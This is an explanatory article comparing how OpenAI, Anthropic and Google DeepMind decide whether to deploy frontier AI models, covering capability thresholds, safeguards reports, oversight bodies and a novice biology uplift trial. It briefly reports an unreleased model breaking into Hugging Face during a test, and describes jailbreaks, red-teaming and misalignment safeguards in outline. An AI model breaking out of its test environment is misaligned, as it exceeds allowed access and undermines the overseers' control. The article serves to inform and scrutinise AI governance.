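# Safety advisory groups and the decision to deploy an AI model

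## What does a safety advisory group do, and who makes the final decision?

A safety advisory group is a group of senior staff at an AI company who review how much damage a new model could do and recommend whether to release it and on what conditions. The best documented one is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which the company created in December 2023 as part of its Preparedness Framework, a published policy on AI capabilities that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision.

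When a model is nearly ready and its test results are worrying, someone has to approve deployment, refuse it or delay it, usually on incomplete evidence. In August 2026, a few days of internal tests on Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, pointed to a large advance in coding and hacking ability. OpenAI concluded one evening that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

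### The terms of the decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. An engineered epidemic could qualify, but a gang's theft of a few million dollars with a chatbot's help would not. OpenAI handles that sort of misuse through its other policies.

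A threat model describes who could cause a severe harm, what steps they would take, and what the AI model would contribute. In OpenAI's biological example, a novice with basic technical training tries to make a known biological weapon. The work has five stages, from the first idea to releasing the weapon, and the model contributes expert knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Uplift is how much the model improves that person's chances compared with other tools. If novices with the model complete a task that equally trained novices with a search engine fail, the difference between them is the uplift. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so the standard does not rise as ordinary chatbots improve.

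A model that provides enough uplift crosses a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk, for instance by enabling a novice to make a known biological threat. A model at Critical opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models at High, and during development as well for models at Critical.

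A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its users or verifying who they are. Red-teaming means trying to make the model or its safeguards fail. For example, OpenAI might hire biologists to try to get forbidden answers out of the model. A particularly damaging find is a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that defeats refusals across many harmful requests. An example would be a block of text that gets the model to answer almost any question about weapons placed after it.

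Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. For example, a patient attacker who spreads a project over many accounts might still get past the monitoring. Baseline risk is the risk that exists without this deployment. If another company already sells an equally capable model with weaker refusals, the attacker can use that model instead. Marginal risk is the risk the new release adds to that baseline, which could be small in this example.

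Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff and systems, such as running coding agents on company servers before any customer has access. OpenAI's rules cover part of this by requiring safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, before the company uses a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one for its reasoning model o1. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a safety case for a training run, a developer might argue that the model cannot reach the internet and support the claim with records of failed attempts to break out. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases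 for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats them as an aspiration for AI rather than a standard the company already meets.

### From test results to a launch

Under version 2 of the framework (April 2025), staff first run automated evaluations on every covered model and put the results into a Capabilities Report, with remarks on how to interpret them. For example, they might report a high score on laboratory troubleshooting but note that some of the questions were probably in the model's training data. The SAG reads the report and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive" to gather evidence that takes more time and money, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

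For a model over a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways severe harm could occur in this deployment, match each to its safeguards, and give evidence of how well those safeguards work. They also estimate the residual risk and note any significant limitations of the evidence. For the novice who wants to make a weapon, staff might pair requests for troubleshooting help with refusal training and report how often red-teamers still got an answer.

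The SAG then weighs four inputs:

- the model's capability level, from the Capabilities Report
- the threat model, with advice from experts where the group needs it
- the safeguards and their effectiveness, from the Safeguards Report
- the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, including any public evidence of how those companies protect them

OpenAI gives no formula for combining these, so the SAG has to use its judgement. It can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them inadequate and recommend other deployment conditions or stronger safeguards. The options don't include ruling out deployment permanently, though recommending a safeguard that doesn't exist yet has much the same effect until someone builds it. OpenAI also asks the SAG to keep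 its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk.

The recommendation and its rationale go to "OpenAI Leadership", which the company defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. Leadership makes the go or no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require the committee's approval before a launch.

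OpenAI announced that committee in May 2024. Later that year, Quartz listed its members as Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University (chair), Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman, though the membership may have changed since. One of the committee's first jobs was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, after which it recommended independent governance for safety and security. OpenAI said it was adopting the recommendation. The committee also examined the criteria and test results that OpenAI used to judge whether o1 was fit for launch.

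The SAG does settle a few matters itself. It approves the threat models, rules on whether ambiguous cases fall under the framework, and can call for deep dives. These powers probably matter a good deal. OpenAI designs its evaluations around the threat models, so it may never test for a route to harm that the SAG leaves out.

### Membership and working rules

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its safety advisory group. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them for continuity. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a split among the members need not cause a deadlock.

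OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the SAG's participation and that the SAG cannot "filibuster", or delay a launch by withholding its view. If important new information about a model emerges suddenly, staff can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership.

The framework does not name the SAG's members or specify the group's size, quorum or required mix of expertise. It describes the SAG as an internal, cross-functional group of company leaders, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to "internal safety leaders". The SAG may seek independent expert opinions, but the framework does not require it to include anyone from outside the company.

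Some of the people connected with the group are publicly known. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Under the framework, the SAG oversees the policy in partnership with the leader of the safety organisation, which is presumably Jain's post, but the framework does not specify whether that leader is a member of the group.

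OpenAI made the remark about Jain while denying a report in the Financial Times. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) says the newspaper had reported that OpenAI dissolved its central Preparedness team in July and moved senior staff into other teams. A spokesperson replied that the company had not disbanded the team. The dispute is relevant to the SAG because the group depends on reports that other people write. In 2023 OpenAI assigned that work to the Preparedness team by name, but Version 2 assigns it to no particular team. A reorganisation like the one reported would therefore not obviously break the published rules, even if it affected the quality of the reports.

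OpenAI commits to documenting the reports, the SAG's decision and its reasoning internally. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for very sensitive material. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its evaluations and its reasons for deploying, but it does not commit to publishing the SAG's recommendation. Outsiders will therefore often be unable to tell whether leadership followed the advice or overrode it. This matters for the later question of whether such a body can restrain the company that appoints it.

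### From the 2023 beta to version 2

The basic decision-making chain has not changed since OpenAI (2023) issued the beta version of the framework on 18 December 2023. In that version, the SAG advised, leadership decided, and the board could overrule leadership's decisions. The beta version also included the sentence about filibustering. Version 2 changed the standard for release and several arrangements around the chain.

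The beta set four levels of risk, from low to critical, for each of four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Staff scored each model before and after "mitigations", the beta's word for safeguards, by running the same evaluations on both versions. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after mitigations was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

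Version 2 replaced the four levels with the High and Critical thresholds. It now tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement most closely. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and put nuclear and radiological risk, along with some forms of autonomy, into a category for further research. It also dropped the before-and-after scoring, calling it flawed, and introduced Safeguards Reports instead.

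| Provision | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of the SAG | By leadership, in consultation with the board | By leadership; no mention of consultation |
| Regular reporting | Monthly report to the SAG, leadership and the board | Reports tied to deployments; no monthly report |
| Information for the board | Appropriate documents, without the board having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and a right to require reports |
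| Bar for release | Risk of medium or below after mitigations | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the evaluations | Third-party testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and it is available |
| Emergency drills | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | Lower priority, in favour of continuous red-teaming |

Most of the governance changes in the table loosen a fixed duty. Version 2's description of the SAG's recommendations also omits the beta's statement that a pause in deployment or development might be necessary as a last resort. But version 2 does require the SAG to review residual risk for each covered deployment, and it names the board committee that oversees the process.

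It is less clear whether the new bar for release is lower. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's comparison of the two texts, praises the more sensible structure and the attention to misalignment during internal deployment. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the wording, since "sufficiently" leaves the SAG and leadership to judge how much is enough. However, the old ceiling was less strict than it looks, because OpenAI did its own scoring and the beta allowed that restricting a model to trusted parties might be enough to lower its risk from high to medium.

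### The rules in force in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said that day "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new document refers readers to the 2025 appendix for details of who decides on deployment.

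OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a much lower bar for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The company must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. Recommendations from the SAG and external experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate". It is unclear whether that qualifier applies only to the experts or also to the SAG.

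The SAG is also one of seven parties that may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, along with executive leadership, the general counsel and the heads of several functions. OpenAI's legal department runs the update process. The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI now describes as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees material changes, as do the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company responsible for OpenAI's models in the EU. For the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, the SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to leadership.

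On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The announcement followed worrying results from Astra and a test in which one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thinks the document no longer fits the systems it is building. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* more mildly describes a plan to "evolve" the framework.

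OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by mid-November 2026. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its precautions at each stage from research through internal use to public release. Version 2 therefore still seems to be the governing document, even though OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the April 2025 framework.

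## Who makes this decision at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide together whether to deploy a model. There is no standing committee between them and the staff who assess the models. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an internal "governance function" that it does not identify.

### How Anthropic approves a risk assessment

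Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company rewrote it as version 3.0 in February 2026 and revised it four times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect.

The main document under the new policy is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers every model that is publicly available on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication, and some models that only Anthropic's staff use. Unlike OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, Risk Reports are not tied to a model's launch, so customers may have been using a model for months before a report covers it.

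Anthropic's experts on each subject assess the risks and draft a report. They then ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders too. The report and comments go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power over the board's membership.

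The natural reading is that both officers have to agree. But Anthropic does not say what happens if they disagree, who appoints the RSO, or whether anything protects an RSO who refuses to sign. The RSO is an employee, so opposing the CEO would presumably take some courage.

Anthropic sets out fewer steps for launches between Risk Reports. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it has to publish an analysis of that model. For a model used only inside the company, it has to do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The RSO still has to approve "relevant" deployment decisions, but Anthropic doesn't specify drafting, comment and joint approval steps for analyses of a single model, as it does for Risk Reports. This looks like a gap, since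 review matters most when a much more capable model is released.

### The standard Anthropic applies

Until February 2026, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and discuss whether its models have crossed any of the policy's capability thresholds. For each threshold, the policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to have and a usually more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry set on its own.

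Suppose a model could do the work of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new biological weapon as deadly as COVID-19. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons, and to extend them to the most likely routes to this new threat. For the industry as a whole, it recommends making it unlikely that even a well-funded group could reliably jailbreak the model or cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. If Anthropic carried out its own plan but did not meet its recommendation for the industry, the CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could still approve deployment if they judged the benefits large enough. The company would then have to discuss the shortfall in its Risk Report.

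This gives the two officers a lot of discretion. In a list relayed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticizes Anthropic because version 3 of the policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. It still commits to delaying development and deployment in certain situations, which it defines by what its competitors are doing, and says it remains free to pause in others.

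### Who can see or challenge Anthropic's decision

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the company's board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* (October 2026). Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised the Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and committed to briefing it regularly.

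Ordinarily, neither the board nor the Trust has to approve a Risk Report. They receive it after the CEO and RSO have approved it, and the policy has no procedure for either to reverse that approval. A board can still normally overrule its chief executive, and the Trust could appoint different directors, though that would be a slow way to object to one deployment.

There are two special cases, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, picks out:

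- The board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on low marginal risk.
- An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

Both depend on how Anthropic describes its own situation. A model counts as highly capable if the company concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. One way a model can cross it is if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

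In November 2026 it became unclear how this test applies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had assessed Anthropic's August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the company's models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, the company had concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. But the duty to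 obtain outside review applies when a report covers a highly capable *model*, so it is unclear whether the company-wide finding triggers it.

At least 200 Anthropic employees see the complete Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance see a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give the complete version to all regular-clearance staff. The company narrowed this access because some of the material is very sensitive and its staff is growing. The change probably reduces the risk of leaks, but fewer people can now notice when the public version leaves out something important.

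Staff can also report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they prefer, and Anthropic commits to protecting them from retaliation for doing so. They can send a report to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, the recipients must include a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of any that prove correct and involve a material safety risk.

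This channel is for breaches of procedure. An employee who thinks the CEO and RSO followed every step but reached the wrong answer would have to object in the comments on the draft instead. Anthropic's roughly annual outside compliance review also checks only procedure, not the substance of decisions. Anthropic's account of its first year under the policy describes the kind of problem such a check finds. The company had finished one round of evaluations three days late and, in others, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

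The CEO and RSO also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which retells a TechCrunch report from November 2026, says Anthropic was considering a policy update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed decision-maker

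The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) are Critical Capability Levels, levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For example, a model reaches the level for weapons of mass destruction if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Other levels cover cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

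The company tests each new frontier model against these levels before its first external release, with an exception for small, low-risk models. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels so that it gets a warning before a model reaches one of those levels between full assessments. If a model reaches a level, the company develops safeguards, tests them and assesses the residual risk. For a critical level, it also needs a safety case. For a model that is very good at hacking, the safety case might cite the small number of customers with access and red-teamers' failure to get past the model's refusals.

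Google DeepMind can release a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the residual risk acceptable. For models that reach the levels for AI research or misalignment, the same rule covers high-risk internal uses, such as having the model automate research or build the company's security systems. Requiring approval before these uses begin is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which lets the company wait until its next Risk Report to account for a decision to use a model internally.

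But DeepMind never identifies the governance function. It could be a committee, an executive, or different groups for different models. In the framework's single paragraph on governance, the company describes its responsibilities as clearly defined and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation, but it gives no job titles and names no bodies. In an earlier post on the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) assigned the review of safety cases to a "corporate governance body", which it also didn't identify.

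*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new tier of thresholds but calls the governance section "thin" and objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That criticism seems fair. Google may well have a clear chain of approval, but it hasn't published one, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who approve a safety case are also responsible for launching the product.

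DeepMind can also skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the same unnamed function judges that the residual risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a critical level. That is probably sensible for small tests, but it makes the identity of the decision-maker more important.

DeepMind requires safeguards to reduce the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". The company weighs how well the safeguards work, how widely it is releasing the model and how often related harm has happened before. For misuse, it can also consider what other public models already offer. It sets no numerical limit and says safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

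The framework doesn't describe a way for the board, staff or outside reviewers to challenge an approval. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with governments where that would help. The company reviews the framework and its own compliance at least once a year and sends the results to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which the framework doesn't name.

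### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft, Meta and xAI have published frameworks too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them among twelve developers with such policies, and identifies capability thresholds as a common element. The list does not show who approves a release at any of the three, and it cites versions of the Anthropic and DeepMind policies that both companies have since replaced. Having a threshold is little evidence that a developer has a named decision-maker, as DeepMind's framework shows.

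The table compares the three developers whose procedures are set out above and in the previous section.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the evidence? | Staff, in Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | In-house subject experts, in Risk Reports | Not specified; inside and outside experts help "as needed" |
| Who reviews it? | The SAG | Colleagues who comment on the draft, and usually trusted outsiders | An unnamed governance function |
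| Who decides? | The CEO or the CEO's designee | The CEO and RSO; also the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The same unnamed function |
| What is the standard? | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Benefits justify the risks | Added likelihood of harm is "acceptable" |
| Who else can see or reverse it? | A board committee can review it; the board can reverse it | The board, the Trust and at least 200 staff see the full report; no stated procedure for reversal | Not specified |

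### A committee that advises or officers who sign

The CEO has great power under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs. The main difference is that OpenAI's CEO can reject the recommendation of the company's safety committee, while Anthropic's CEO apparently needs a member of the safety staff to sign off.

Suppose that three days before a company plans to launch a model, two of its biologists conclude that the safeguards against weapons questions are too easy to get around. At OpenAI, they would try to persuade the SAG, which could recommend stronger safeguards. The CEO would then have to either follow that documented recommendation or overrule it. At Anthropic, the biologists would need to persuade the RSO, who could refuse to approve the launch. If the RSO approved it anyway, the company would have a record of any objections that individuals had written down, but no group recommendation.

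A standing committee can build up experience more easily. Its members see one model after another, so they can notice if the company accepts weaker evidence each time. Having a committee also separates what the evidence shows from whether to launch. The SAG can conclude that safeguards are inadequate without having to answer for the lost revenue. And a junior researcher may find it easier to disagree with the CEO if a group of senior colleagues has already done so.

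The drawback is that responsibility is easier to blur. If a launch goes badly, OpenAI's leadership can say it followed the SAG's advice, while the SAG can say its role was only advisory. A committee can also settle on a compromise that none of its members would have defended alone.

Naming officers makes it much clearer who has to answer for an approval, and the RSO cannot say that the decision belonged to someone else. Two people can also act faster than a committee, which helps when a safeguard fails on a weekend. But this arrangement depends heavily on one employee's judgement and independence. If the RSO is overworked or too close to the CEO, Anthropic's ordinary procedure requires no one else's agreement. Colleagues who comment on a draft have no vote, and the policy does not require the officers to answer them.

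Anthropic partly makes up for this by automatically sending those comments to the board and the Trust. OpenAI's directors can demand reports, but they have to think to ask for them. An Anthropic director who reads the file would see the objections of the company's own experts without having to know they existed, though in most cases only after the two officers had approved the report.

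## How is a model judged capable enough to need safeguards?

OpenAI's SAG compares a model's test results with a written description of a dangerous ability and judges whether the model has it. The tests measure that ability only indirectly, because nobody can ask a beginner to build a real biological weapon and see whether a chatbot helps. The main difficulty is choosing good indirect tests and deciding how far to trust them.

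### From a novice's plan to a threshold

The novice in OpenAI's biological example has to get through five stages, which OpenAI calls ideation (choosing an agent), acquisition (obtaining it), magnification (growing more of it), formulation (preparing it for use) and release.

A model probably adds little to the choice of agent, because libraries and search engines already cover the well-known ones. It may add more at the laboratory stages, where experiments often fail for reasons that a trained biologist would quickly guess but a beginner would not. A model that gives good troubleshooting advice at any hour could keep a novice going at the point where most would give up.

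Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that biosecurity experts broadly agreed that making biological weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, fails easily and often depends on one or more "bottleneck steps". A model would mostly contribute through repeated help over a long period. Anthropic therefore does not design its strongest protections around single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It keeps the details of its threat models private to avoid encouraging attempts.

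A model adds more danger by helping with a bottleneck than by helping with an easy step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan has five independent steps, and the novice has an 80% chance of completing each of four but only a 5% chance of completing the fifth. The chance of completing the whole plan is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 2%. If a model makes one of the easy steps certain, that chance rises to about 2.6%. If it instead raises the hard step from 5% to 50%, the chance rises to about 20%. A model that does well on one narrow part of a biology exam could therefore add much more danger than a model that does well on most of the exam but not on that part.

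OpenAI turns this chain into a threshold by writing down the ability that would remove the obstacle. For biology at the High level, that ability is giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. Domain experts then write tests that approximate it. The current tests cover sensitive information at all five stages and check whether the model itself can use relevant tools, for instance to order materials over the internet.

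### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI tests for a capability at every covered deployment only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which the company drew partly from Meta's framework:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible way for the capability to cause harm that meets the framework's definition of severe.
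- Net new: with the tools of 2021, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to prevent it once the process had begun.

OpenAI judges that biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria, but that nuclear weapons do not, although they can cause severe harm. It argues that it cannot fully study their development outside a classified setting, and that physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, would stop most people. This is reasonable, but it means a risk can drop out of routine testing partly because it is hard to test.

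The table gives the two thresholds for each area. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with tools attached, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
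| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown either by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

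These descriptions require different kinds of evidence. The High threshold in biology concerns what a person can do with the model, so testers would ideally compare people who have access to it with people who don't. In cybersecurity, they can have the model attack a practice network on its own and see how far it gets. For self-improvement, OpenAI has to estimate how much faster its own researchers work with the model, which is difficult once they all use it.

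Another problem with the Critical threshold for self-improvement is that OpenAI could confirm several months of fivefold progress only after those months had passed, when its oversight might already have fallen behind. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent, but gives no test for recognising such an agent.

The clearest example of models that fall between High and Critical is in cybersecurity. In July 2026 OpenAI treated its three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the two stronger models, Sol and Terra, could find flaws and pieces of exploits. OpenAI did not rate them Critical because in tests they could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by themselves.

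In November OpenAI gave the Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for security researchers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That number alone would not settle the classification, because the first Critical condition concerns what a model does without human intervention, and "helped" leaves open how much people contributed.

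The wording of the cybersecurity thresholds also matters because cybersecurity is the only area in which crossing a threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment. The outside comparison *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about these thresholds for this reason. If OpenAI sets them too high, it may leave those safeguards out of a model that needs them. OpenAI partly addresses this elsewhere in the framework. If a model is High in any area and can carry out long harmful operations without direction, the potential response includes a report on safeguards against misalignment.

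### The Capabilities Report

The testing rules apply to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. They also apply to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. Major changes in how the company offers an existing model also fall under the rules, such as releasing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A smaller model derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly.

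Staff begin with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. Suppose staff set the warning line at 70% on a troubleshooting test, and the new model scores 74%. Nobody can then claim that the line was meant to be 80%, although they can still argue that the test was poor.

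The model in these tests differs from the one customers get. Staff use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and run it at its most capable settings. They also give it the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If OpenAI intends to release the weights, testers may also train the model further on the task (fine-tuning), because attackers could do so.

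Testing a model with its refusals removed measures its ability separately from its safeguards. A model that can explain how to rescue a failed experiment but refuses to would score badly on an ordinary test and look harmless until somebody found a jailbreak. The SAG needs to know what the model could contribute if its refusals failed, and it considers how likely they are to fail when it reads the Safeguards Report.

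OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability. People keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so a score of 60% means only that the model can do at least that well. Scores also vary with how much thinking the model does on each problem, so OpenAI reports a curve across levels of effort for GPT-5.6 instead of one number. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that a model has an ability, while a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one.

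The SAG can then conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI allows it to conclude that the model has not crossed that threshold, and to recommend no further action, if the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds.

In the example of the 74% score, the SAG could not clear the model on the automated results alone, but it would not have to rate the model High either. It might find that the test left out the step where novices usually fail, and commission a laboratory study. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, so that work could continue during the study.

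OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains very little about the tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes this omission and calls the evaluations in OpenAI's system cards "a mixed bag". The choice of tests and warning lines may matter more than the wording of the thresholds, because it determines which models get a closer look.

### When novices try the laboratory work

A controlled laboratory study is about the best evidence the SAG could get in biology, but even its results can be hard to interpret. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the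 other 76 to use the internet without AI tools. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous answers.

The participants worked on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received goals, safety training and a well-stocked laboratory, but no protocols. They had to work out which materials to use from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

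Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, so the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

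Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a pooled analysis, which the team devised after seeing how few people had finished, the estimated gain on a typical task was about 1.4-fold, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62.

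The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn ordinary students into competent virus-makers within two months. It also suggests that automated tests overstate how much a model helps a novice. Leading models had already beaten experts on written tests of troubleshooting, yet in the laboratory they often supplied incorrect DNA sequences, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

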